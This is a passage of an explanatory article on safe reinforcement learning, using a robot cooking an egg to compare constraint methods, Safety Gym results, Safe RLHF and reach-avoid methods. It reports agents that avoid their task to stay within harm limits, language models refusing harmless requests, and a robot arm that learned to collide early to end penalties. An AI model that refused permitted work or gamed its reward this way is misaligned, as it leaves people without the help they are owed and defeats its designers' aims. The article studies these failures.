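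With low heat available, the best policy under the same limit is to cook hastily 55% of the time and carefully the rest. It earns 5.46 points and still burns 5% of the eggs. Always cooking carefully would burn none but earn only 4.46 points, so the agent burns as many eggs as the limit allows. The multiplier is now 20, which accounts for the one-point difference (0.05 × 20 = 1).

If burning is avoidable and the designer wants none of it, the limit on burning has to be zero. With that limit, the agent cooks carefully on the stove with two settings but leaves every egg raw on the stove with only high heat.

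### What exactly to limit

The 5% is an average over all runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a limit on average cost as one of seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Because the egg can burn only once, a limit on the average cost is equivalent to a limit on the probability of any burning, but the two limits differ when a harm can happen repeatedly.

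Suppose hot butter can splash out of the pan, and each splash has a cost of 1. One robot splashes once in 10% of its runs, and another splashes ten times in 1% of its runs. Both average 0.1 splashes per run, so any limit on expected cost either permits both or rules out both. A 5% limit on the probability of any splash would rule out the first robot and permit the second, even though the second robot's bad runs are much worse.

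A limit on the probability of at least one violation is hard to enforce directly. Wachi and colleagues explain that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions, such as a simple known formula for how the system moves. One approximation limits the expected number of violations instead. This is cautious because the expected number is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation.

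A designer can also set a limit for every step. The hasty policy burns 1% of eggs at the second step (0.1 × 0.1) and 8.1% at the third (0.81 × 0.1). A limit of 5% per step would force the agent to be more careful at the third step but still let 6% of eggs burn in total. A per-step limit can allow more total harm as the task gets longer.

The strictest limits must hold in every run, not just on average. An example is a limit on a total, such as "Never use more than 20 grams of butter." An agent can keep to it by including in its state how much of the 20 grams is left and never using more than that in one step. Wachi and colleagues track a remaining safety budget in the same way to turn any limit on a total into a limit on each step.

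They conclude that limits that must hold in every run usually give more safety and less reward than limits on averages, and that the choice should depend on how much safety the problem requires. In practice, the choice may depend on the available software, since the widely used open-source libraries mostly implement limits on a total cost, either on average or in every run. The choice matters much less when the limit is zero, because an agent whose expected number of burnt eggs is zero also has no chance of burning one at any step.

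### How an algorithm finds the price

Lagrangian training adjusts the multiplier λ as the agent learns. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates its reward and cost. It changes the policy slightly to increase reward minus λ times cost, then raises λ if the cost was above the limit or lowers it if the cost was below.

Adjusting λ during training can make the agent switch between policies indefinitely. In the egg example, suppose λ starts at 0, the limit is 5%, and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ in every round. After each round, the algorithm changes λ by 100 times the gap between the burning rate and the limit. The hasty policy is 4.1 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 4.1 per round and reaches 20.5 after five rounds. The agent then switches to the careful policy, which is 5 points under the limit, so λ drops to 15.5 and the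 agent becomes hasty again. It keeps alternating this way and is hasty in 55% of rounds.

The agent burns 5% of eggs on average over all rounds, but the policy at the end of any one round burns either 9.1% or none. Whether the finished agent meets the limit therefore depends on when training stops. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, raise the same problem for language models. The guarantees for Lagrangian training hold only on average over training, and nobody can average a large model's policies into one that satisfies them. A neural network changes less abruptly than the egg agent, and variants such as PID Lagrangian methods damp the swings, but the amount of harm can still oscillate around the limit.

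Setting the limit to zero causes a different problem, because the cost can't be below zero and so λ can never fall. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that this makes the outcome depend heavily on λ's starting value, since a small λ can permit unsafe behaviour and a large one can leave the agent permanently too cautious. In the egg example, an agent that burns many eggs early on could push λ past 69 before it has learned to use low heat. It would then stop cooking, and because λ can't fall, cooking would never become worthwhile again.

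Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, recalculates the trade-off between reward and harm at every update instead of adjusting a penalty weight carried over from the last one. It considers only policies close to the current one, in a *trust region* where its estimates of reward and harm should be accurate. If any policies in that region meet the limit on harm, CPO moves to whichever of them has the highest estimated reward. If none do, it takes a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces harm as much as the region allows.

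The recovery step can lead an agent to avoid the task. Wagner and colleagues give an example with two decisions. The agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, where one action earns the reward and the other does harm. The best policy enters and picks the rewarded action without doing harm. But an agent that still sometimes picks the harmful action can reduce harm by entering less often, and with a harm limit of zero, CPO never raises the probability of entering. If the agent entered in 20% of episodes at the start, it can never earn more than 20% of the available reward. An egg agent would similarly light the stove less and less often instead of learning to turn the heat down at level 2.

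SB-TRPO has no recovery step. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible in that step (75% in the main experiments), which leaves some room to improve the reward. For small problems with a finite number of states, the idealised version provably ends up with the lowest possible cost and the highest reward possible at that cost.

### Safety Gym and its successor

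Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to compare such algorithms. A simulated robot moves around a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is either a simple one called Point, a wheeled one called Car or a four-legged one called Doggo. Depending on the task, it must avoid hazardous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

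In the experiments, every step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1. The limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could make unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps and still meet it. The researchers tested PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost, as well as CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The table gives averages over 18 environments, with three training runs in each, as a percentage of PPO's result.

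| Algorithm | Reward | Cost in excess of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost most of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit almost everywhere, contradicting earlier findings in its favour. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's reward in the less crowded environments and only 15% in the more crowded ones. Plain PPO learned to walk the four-legged robot to its goals, but PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward with the same robot because it stayed within or close to the limit by not doing the task.

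Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls Safety Gymnasium the modern successor to Safety Gym. Wagner and colleagues used Safety Gymnasium to rerun ten earlier methods with a cost limit of zero. They measured the share of episodes without any violation and the average reward when an episode with a violation counts as zero. The second measure is like giving a cook no credit for a burnt egg. These are some of the results for the Point robot on the harder version of the goal task.

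| Method | Episodes without a violation | Reward, unsafe episodes counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |

The safest methods did worse at the task than a robot that stood still would have. A robot earns reward for moving towards the goal, so standing still should score about zero, but CPO's score was negative. CPO was also much safer here than PPO-Lagrangian, the reverse of the 2019 ranking. The limit had changed from 25 to zero and the implementations were different, so neither ranking is strong evidence about other set-ups.

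SB-TRPO offered the best compromise on this task, but 68% is far from safe, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when such an agent is deployed. They compared their method with others at default settings, under a limit that many of those methods weren't designed for, so SB-TRPO's advantage may be smaller against carefully tuned methods. On one easier task, in which a hopping robot must stay under a speed limit, both SB-TRPO and CPO completed every episode without a violation and earned similar rewards.

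The researchers also reran the earlier methods with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used up the extra allowance and became much less safe for little extra reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe. The egg agent likewise uses up its 5% allowance, but it gets a full point for each burnt egg.

Safety filters, like the one on the hot-dog robots, can also improve on these numbers. The safety-filtering paper reports that even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training while matching or beating standard constrained methods on Safety Gymnasium. However, a filter has to let the agent finish its task, and someone has to know which actions it should block.

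### Can reward do the job alone?

Some researchers think separate costs are unnecessary. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, so a designer should simply write a better reward. They set out to find the smallest penalty that guarantees safe behaviour whatever the rest of the rewards are, and they call it the Minmax penalty. Written as a (negative) reward for reaching an unsafe state, it is the lower of R_min and

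(R_min − R_max) × D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the longest average finishing time among policies that always finish eventually. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if the agent fully controls what happens and close to 0 if the outcome is almost entirely random.

In the simplest example, an agent loses 1 point per step and can reach its goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. If the penalty for the unsafe state is no larger than the loss for an ordinary step, the agent goes there to save a point. The formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2 / 1 = −2, and with any penalty larger than 2 the agent goes to the goal. A long or unpredictable task needs a larger penalty, because the agent has more to gain by ending it early.

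*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) sets its penalty by a similar comparison. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses a fixed amount at every later step. That amount must be large enough that the most rewarding path into an unsafe state scores worse than the least rewarding path that stays safe forever. The argument depends on harm following an unsafe action within a known number of steps, because discounting could otherwise shrink a distant penalty to almost nothing.

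The Minmax penalty formula has no finite answer for the egg, even though a penalty just above 20 is enough to stop the burning. The formula uses C, which is calculated from the two policies whose chances of a safe ending differ least. Lifting the egg at once and cooking it carefully are both certain not to burn it, so C is 0, but the theorem requires C to be above 0.

For practical use, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as the gap between the lowest and highest values it has seen, which amounts to setting C to 1. In the egg example, that gap starts at 11 points (from −1 to 10), about half the penalty needed. High heat burns the egg only one time in ten, so the penalty must be large enough to deter the agent from a small risk. The researchers expect the estimate to grow with each accident in an unpredictable environment, but that means burning more eggs, and the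 estimate is not guaranteed to grow enough.

They tested the method on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and where 25% of its moves were random. Large fixed penalties slowed learning and small ones produced unsafe agents, while the learned penalty balanced learning speed and safety reasonably well. They also report that, in Safety Gym tasks modified so that a collision ended the episode, their agents learned to reach the goal while avoiding hazards, whereas earlier methods often violated the constraints. A collision that ends the episode is much more like burning the egg than the brief contacts in the original tasks are.

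The claim that reward is enough therefore holds for some of a designer's aims. If the designer wants as little harm as possible and the agent can finish the task harmlessly, a large enough penalty will produce the careful policy. The designer still has to specify which states are unsafe, which is most of the work of writing a cost function. If the agent can't finish the task harmlessly, minimising harm means leaving the egg raw, so an agent guaranteed to be safe is useless. If the designer will accept some harm, a limit can produce the 5% mixture, but a fixed penalty can't.

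### Answering and refusing

Developers face the same choice when they train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, much as a single reward had to cover both cooking the egg and burning it.

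Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two. People judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the developers train a reward model on one set of judgements and a cost model on the other. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective as

maximise E[helpfulness] − β × KL subject to E[harmfulness] ≤ d

where E is an average over prompts and answers, and the KL term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version. This is a constrained decision process in which, as Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, set it out, the state is the text so far and an action adds the next word or part of a word. Safe RLHF solves it with PPO and an adjustable multiplier, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

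A language model that refuses a request is like an agent that leaves the egg raw to avoid burning it. Refusing nearly always satisfies the safety constraint, but it doesn't help someone with a harmless question. The comparison isn't exact, because refusing a harmful request is correct, whereas a raw egg is always a failure. *AlphaAlign* (2025) therefore defines safety alignment as both refusing harmful requests and giving helpful answers to harmless ones.

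The limit in Safe RLHF applies to the average cost, so it too works as an allowance. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it as a relaxation of a limit on each answer. In that paper's account, harmless answers can have negative costs, so with a limit of zero, nine answers at −1 could offset one at +9. In the egg model, no number of well-cooked eggs could offset a burnt one, because the cost is never below zero.

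Pandit and colleagues keep the average but replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

J_r − λ × max(J_c − d, 0)

In the egg example, if the agent can use only high heat and the limit on burning is 5%, cooking more than 55% of the time gains 69 points for each extra burnt egg but loses λ points under this penalty. Any λ above 69 therefore makes the agent stop at exactly 55%, which an ordinary penalty can't do. The penalty here depends on the overall burning rate, so an algorithm has to estimate that rate over many episodes instead of subtracting points each time an egg burns.

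Pandit and colleagues prove that if the reward's absolute value never exceeds R_max, a penalty weight λ of at least R_max / ε keeps harm within ε of the limit. A policy can't gain more than the maximum reward by going over the limit, so a high enough penalty outweighs the gain from any large excess. To keep burning within one percentage point of the limit in the egg example, the formula gives a λ of 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, far more than the 69 that is enough. In their experiments, the researchers used a moderate fixed λ without calculating R_max, so the theorem helps explain why the method could work but doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays near the limit. Human evaluators preferred the model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

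Pandit and colleagues' criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model may matter more than their new penalty. The cost model is trained partly on comparisons, so given two harmless answers, it still has to rate one as more harmful. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, and a small example in the paper shows that the comparisons can cause the model to rate a harmless answer as unsafe. The model also reacted to alarming words, rating as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. This is like a kitchen sensor that sometimes reports a raw egg as burnt, and an agent can't reliably learn what to avoid from a limit based on such readings. The examples come from a paper proposing a competing method, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

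Another successor, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), trains the model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests whether the finished model meets the real limit with high confidence. A similar test for the egg-cooking agent could require it to cook 59 eggs in a row without burning one. An agent with a true burning rate of 5% or more would pass less than 5% of the time. This addresses the worry about when training stops, because the test applies to the model that will be used. In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

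According to the 2026 paper on reward augmentation, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with a form of supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original approach, applying a multiplier that gives harm more weight when the expected cost is over the limit, though it tests this on a model with only 70 million parameters.

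These methods all depend on what the labellers count as harm. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's reason for asking. In one of their test prompts, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The answer they label safe says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith.

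## Requiring success without harm: reach-avoid methods

In a *reach-avoid problem*, the agent must get into a *target set* of states without first entering a *forbidden set*. In the egg model, the target set is level 3 (cooked) and the forbidden set is level 4 (burnt). The agent fails if it burns the egg or serves it raw, whereas a limit on burning alone doesn't require the agent to cook anything.

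The *reach-avoid set* contains the states from which the agent can reach the target while staying safe throughout. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain that a state may be outside this set even if the agent could achieve either aim separately from there, because the two aims may need incompatible actions. If a paper towel is stuck beside the burner, the agent can cook the egg or prevent a fire by keeping the stove off, but it can't do both.

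### The chance of success

Heat affects the egg partly at random, so the useful quantity is the probability of success. Let V(s) be the highest probability, from state s, of reaching the target before any harm. It is 1 at level 3, and 0 at level 4 or once the agent has lifted a raw egg. For every other state,

V(s) = the maximum over actions of the average V(next state)

This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that may follow it. On a stove with only high heat, the values come from working backwards:

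V(2) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.900

V(1) = 0.9 × 0.900 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.910

V(0) = 0.9 × 0.910 + 0.1 × 0.900 = 0.909

Suppose the designer requires a 95% chance of success, but the best any policy can achieve starting from a raw egg is 91%. The designer learns this before the agent cooks anything, and can get a gentler stove or accept a lower chance of success. With a penalty, the agent either burns 9.1% of eggs or serves them all raw, and the designer can't tell from either result that 95% was impossible.

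In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) build this check into the problem. They choose a probability p and define the set of states from which some policy succeeds with probability at least p. Inside the set, the agent saves effort while keeping its chance of success at p or above. Outside it, the agent maximizes its chance of success. If p is 95% and only high heat is available, a raw egg is outside the set, so the agent would cook it hastily and succeed 90.9% of the time.

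With low heat available, the equation at level 2 becomes V(2) = 0.25 + 0.75 × V(2), which gives V(2) = 1. The agent can then meet any requirement, given unlimited time.

### The point of no return

The egg model lets the agent lift the egg instantly. Suppose instead that lifting takes one step, during which the egg cooks as if on high heat because the arm can't also hold the pan above the flame. The target is now a cooked egg out of the pan. An egg at level 3 in the pan is still edible, but it has passed the *point of no return* because no action can now keep it from burning.

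Avoiding only burnt states is not enough here, because the agent can act too late. If it waits until the egg is cooked before reaching for it, it enters no forbidden state until the egg burns, and it never serves a cooked egg. The best policy starts lifting at level 2, which produces a cooked egg 90% of the time. It must also switch to low heat at level 1, because a double step from there would land on level 3. Solving the Bellman equation gives this policy without any extra rule. Level 3 in the pan gets a value of 0, the same as a burnt egg, which lowers the value of any action that might lead there.

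Cars have the same problem at high speed. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, argue that most safety methods for emergency driving judge only the car's present state, though a car that is still clear of an obstacle may already be unable to avoid it. They count a state as past the point of no return if some disturbance would cause a violation within a set time, whatever the controls do. Under this demanding standard, level 2 would also be past the point of no return for the robot with the slow arm, because a double step during the lift burns the egg, even though nine eggs in ten come out fine.

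Jiang and colleagues use one safety margin for both collisions and loss of control, because a swerve sharp enough to avoid an obstacle can make the car lose control. They estimate which states are still safe from recordings of real cars in extreme manoeuvres, then train a driving policy with a Lagrangian method whose penalty depends on that estimate. They report that, in simulation and on a real car on slippery roads, the policy reached its goal more often than earlier methods and kept larger safety margins.

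### Five steps left

A deadline can make high heat the better choice. Suppose lifting is instant again, the egg is at level 2 and the agent has five heating steps left. We add the number of steps left to the state and again calculate backwards from the last step. With one step left, high heat succeeds 90% of the time and low heat only 25%. With two left, the agent can try low heat first, then use high heat if the egg is still at level 2, for a success rate of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 92.5%.

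| Steps left at level 2 | High heat now | Low heat now, then the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 90% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 96.8% |

The best policy with five steps left is therefore low heat for four steps, then high heat if the egg is still raw. It cooks 96.8% of eggs and burns 3.2%. The table shows that the agent can meet a 95% requirement with four steps left but not with three.

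If the designer forbids any burning, the agent has to use low heat for all five steps. It then cooks 76.3% of the eggs (1 − 0.75⁵), burns none and serves the other 23.7% raw.

The two policies differ because reach-avoid probability counts raw and burnt eggs as equal failures. On the last step, switching from low to high heat cooks 65 more eggs in every 100 and burns 10. An agent maximising its chance of success will therefore choose high heat, however harmful a burnt egg would be. A designer who minds burnt eggs much more than raw ones also needs a separate limit on burning.

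In *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, So, Ge and Fan (2024) acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Two policies that both miss the goal can get the same score even if only one of them is unsafe.

### After the egg is cooked

A reach-avoid problem ends when the agent first enters the target set. Hsu and colleagues point out that the reach-avoid set can therefore include states from which the agent cannot avoid failing eventually, provided it can reach the target first. They consider this useful for some tasks. For example, a car may need to stay out of an intersection only until other traffic can see it.

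This is the same loophole as in the goal "F cooked". An agent that reaches level 3 and leaves the egg in the hot pan has succeeded, even though the egg then burns. The designer can close the loophole by making the target a cooked egg *out of the pan*, where it stays cooked. If a task has no such state where the agent can safely stop, the agent has to reach the target and then stay there. This is called a reach-avoid-stay task, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024).

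In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained simulated robot arms to touch a small target and let each episode run on afterwards, so that a later collision still counted as a failure. The arms reached the target in about 96% of episodes with either of two ways of controlling the joints, so a test that stopped at first contact would have rated the two the same. But with one of them the arm jittered, leaving the target about 20 times per episode, while with the other it almost never left.

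### From worst cases to learned values

Control engineers traditionally solve reach-avoid problems with *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, named after the differential equation at its centre. It gives each state a number whose sign shows whether the agent can succeed from there. Hsu and colleagues write the version for separate time steps as

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), the minimum over actions of V(next state) } }

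Here l(s) is zero or below inside the target set, and g(s) is above zero inside the forbidden set. The inner minimum takes the better of stopping now and continuing. The outer maximum makes V positive if the present state is forbidden, regardless of those two options. The agent can succeed from any state where V is zero or below.

For the egg, l could be the distance from level 3 minus 0.5, and g could be the doneness minus 3.5. If high heat always added exactly one level, then V(4) = 0.5, V(3) = −0.5 and

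V(2) = max{ −1.5, min{ 0.5, −0.5 } } = −0.5

The values at levels 1 and 0 are also −0.5, so the agent can cook a raw egg without burning it.

But high heat sometimes raises the egg two levels instead of one. Hamilton–Jacobi methods usually treat chance as an opponent who picks the worst outcome within a known range. On high heat, the opponent chooses the double step from level 2 and burns the egg. On low heat, it keeps the egg at level 2 forever. V(2) is then 0.5, so by this method no policy can cook the egg safely, even though the careful policy does so with probability 1.

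*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same effect on a one-variable problem. Treating random noise as an opponent made the target appear unreachable from anywhere outside it, while estimating probabilities showed that success was likely from a good part of the range. Planning for the worst case makes sense if there really is an opponent, or if the harm is so bad that even a small chance of it is unacceptable, but it makes less sense for cooking on a stove.

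The traditional calculation also stores a value for every cell of a grid covering all possible states. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, the grid needs 10 billion cells for five variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. They instead learned V from experience with a neural network, as earlier work had done for safety alone.

Learning V this way requires a change to the equation. Before the pan is hot, the agent can wait without changing anything, so on the high-heat stove the probability equation at level 0 is V(0) = max{0.909, V(0)}. The true answer, 0.909, satisfies this, but so does 1. An agent whose initial estimate was 1 for every raw egg would never correct it. Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor γ, which treats each step as if the attempt ends there with probability 1 − γ. Waiting then lowers the chance of success,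 and repeated updates converge to a single answer. They prove that the resulting reach-avoid set never includes a state that the exact one excludes, and that it approaches the exact set as γ approaches 1.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on a task in which a point moves steadily up a screen and can only steer left or right to get past obstacles and reach a target box. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up costs, worked well only with a suitable penalty for hitting an obstacle. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, the agents trained on summed costs failed from starting positions below them. The reach-avoid agent succeeded from nearly every starting position where success was possible. It also stayed further from obstacles, because its value depends on the size of the margin.

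Discounting, however, can make the agent prefer a fast, risky action to a slow, safe one. Suppose the value of each success is γ to the power of the number of steps it took, with γ at 0.95. At level 2, high heat has a value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Low heat always succeeds but takes four steps on average, so its value is only 0.826. The agent would choose high heat and burn a tenth of its eggs. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the value by the average discount over successful runs. In the egg model, this gives the true probabilities of success, 0.855 / 0.95 = 0.9 for high heat and 0.826 / 0.826 = 1 for low heat. However, their algorithm has to learn both the value and the average discount, and they say that the result is not a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of success.

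### Succeeding with the least effort

Maximising the chance of success doesn't make an agent quick. With no deadline, using low heat throughout is as certain to cook the egg as the careful policy, but it takes 12 steps instead of 5.54. So and colleagues therefore look for the policy that uses the least effort among those that reach the target safely. (They call the effort "cost", which is unrelated to the cost that counts burnt eggs.)

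So and colleagues argue that neither of the usual approaches solves this problem. If effort and success are added into one weighted total, the policy with the best score may not be the one the designer wanted. A limit on effort may be impossible to meet if it is too tight, and if it is too loose, the agent ignores effort. A weighted total does work for the egg, where any burning penalty above 20 points leads to the careful policy, which is also the quickest way to cook without burning. But So and colleagues claim that suitable weights don't always exist, and they prove this for one simple problem.

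The RC-PPO algorithm adds to the state a flag that records whether the agent has ever entered the forbidden set and an effort budget that shrinks with each action. The agent succeeds if it reaches the target without entering the forbidden set or letting the budget fall below zero. It trains with many starting budgets, and a search then finds the smallest one that still allows success.

In simulated tasks, RC-PPO reached the target safely about as often as the best earlier methods and used up to 57% less effort. On one task it learned to swing a pendulum back and forth to build momentum, which took longer than forcing it upright but used less energy. The researchers also tried PPO with a wide range of reward weights, but it never matched RC-PPO.

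The theory behind RC-PPO assumes that each action always has the same result in a given state. This assumption removes the difficulty from the egg example. If high heat always added one level, the search would find that a budget of two steps was too small and three was enough, and no egg would ever burn. When So and colleagues added noise to the controls, RC-PPO kept its advantage, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

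Pan and colleagues extended the problem to actions with random results. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the states from which it can succeed with probability p and improving the policy. The policy is trained to use less effort in those states and to succeed more often elsewhere. When these two aims require conflicting changes to the policy, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each. With equal training, it reached the target safely in 78.5% of runs on a robot navigation task, compared with 62.3% for RC-PPO, and in 88.7% of runs on a fixed-wing aircraft task, compared with 74.0%. Neither task involved random results. On two walking-robot tasks with noisy controls, it also reached the target more often than earlier methods and with less effort.

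The main experiments set p to only 0.5, far below the success rate anyone would want from a cook. The trained agents succeeded much more often, in 78% to 94% of runs in one set of results, because the algorithm keeps improving the chance of success whenever this doesn't conflict with saving effort. In these experiments, p served more to adjust the balance between effort and success than to guarantee a particular success rate. When p was 0, a simulated hopping robot saved effort by barely moving, so it didn't reach its goal. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates for moderate effort. From 0.8 upwards, effort rose sharply for very little extra success.

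### Learning the odds from experience

Fontanari and colleagues tackle the narrower task of estimating how likely a given policy is to succeed from each state. Their method learns from recorded steps, without a formula for how the world behaves. It assigns the value 1 to states in the target set and 0 to forbidden states. For any other state, it uses *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimate a little towards the current estimate for whichever state came next.

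Suppose the estimate for level 2 under high heat starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way toward 1 after each cooked egg and toward 0 after each burnt one. The estimate rises to 0.55 if the next egg is cooked and falls to 0.45 if it burns. Since nine eggs in ten are cooked, the estimate climbs until it hovers around 0.9.

The researchers tested their estimates on two simulated systems with 12 variables each, a pair of racing drones and a hopping robot. They ran the policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states per system to check whether the method could identify the states with at least a 99% chance of success. It usually missed fewer dangerous states than a worst-case method, and on the hopping robot it raised almost no false alarms. However, it took about eight and a half hours for the hopping robot, compared with six minutes for the worst-case method.

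In another experiment, they removed the target and trained the network on failures alone. It then classified every state as unsafe, including those from which the robot almost never fell. The only fixed value left in training was the 0 for failure, and it spread to every other state. The same would happen to a network trained on burnt eggs labelled 0 without any cooked eggs labelled 1. So even a designer who only wants to avoid burning the egg has a reason to include the goal of cooking it.

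### Counting failures separately

A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails by doing harm or by not completing the task. Weihing and Eivazi report these two kinds of failure separately, in a benchmark that simulates thousands of robot arms at once on one graphics card. Each arm starts in a random position and has to reach a target anywhere within its range without hitting itself or a randomly placed ball.

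| Robot arm | Reached target safely | Hit itself | Hit the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5e | 86.8% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Franka | 95.2% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

If no episode included both kinds of collision, the remaining 5.7% of UR5e episodes and 2.2% of Franka episodes ran out of time, and the UR5e failed slightly more often by colliding than by running out of time. Without the ball, the UR5e succeeded in 96.1% of episodes and the Franka in 98.8%.

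The researchers rewarded the arm for getting close to the target and penalized it for getting close to the ball, rather than using a reach-avoid equation, despite the benchmark's name. This kind of reward can backfire. When they added too large a penalty for abrupt movement to the simpler task without a ball, the arm learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the penalties. A reach-avoid objective removes that incentive, since ending an attempt by colliding always counts as a failure.

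The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often an arm trained without the ball hit it, 10.3% of episodes in the text and 21.3% in the results table. By either figure, training with the ball at least halved these collisions.

### How far to trust a learned safe set

Learning avoids the grid but introduces errors, which are dangerous when the network wrongly classifies a state as safe. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the network predicted success but the learned policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with three variables. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a chase between two cars, each with six variables. The tasks also differ, so the number of variables may not be the only reason for the increase. Their proof that the discounted set is cautious doesn't apply to the network's approximation of it.

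One recommendation is to treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". Before taking an action, the agent simulates what would happen if it followed the learned policy from then on, and takes the action only if the simulation ends in success. This reduces false successes to zero if the simulator is accurate. A single simulated run wouldn't be enough for cooking an egg, because the outcome depends on chance.

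Fontanari and colleagues tested a similar safeguard for random outcomes. The hopping robot followed a fast policy but switched to a more cautious one whenever its estimated chance of success dropped below 99%. With the amount of noise used in training, this raised the average from 90.8 to 97.2 successes in 100 attempts, still short of 99%. The researchers think the estimates were less accurate in practice because the fast policy led the robot into states that were rare in the training data. Weihing and Eivazi saw a much larger drop of this kind with an arm trained in a 30-centimetre cube, which reached every target there but only 4% of targets across its full range.

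All these methods also need an accurate test for whether a state is forbidden, though a yes-or-no answer is enough. Robots already struggle to recognise a cooked egg from images, let alone a burnt one. If the test misclassified half of the burnt eggs as cooked, the estimated success rate on high heat would rise from 90.9% to 95.5% and appear to meet the impossible 95% requirement. The estimate also excludes any harm that the designer left out of the forbidden set.

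## Avoiding unlisted side effects when the task itself is irreversible

The methods so far protect only what the designer thought to mention. An *impact penalty* is meant to cover everything else by taking points from the agent for changing the world at all. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward. The *baseline* s′ is the state to compare with, such as the kitchen as it was at the start. The *measure of deviation* d says how far the actual state s is from the baseline, and the *weight* β sets how many points each unit of deviation costs.

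Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a penalty for large changes is a rough substitute for a long list of things the designer would want left alone. But cooking an egg is itself a large change to the egg.

### A cooked egg, a burnt egg and a fire

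The simplest measure of deviation is 0 if the agent can still return to the starting state and 1 if it can't. An agent can learn which changes are permanent from the order in which events happen. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites this approach, from 2021, as background for language models that use tools.

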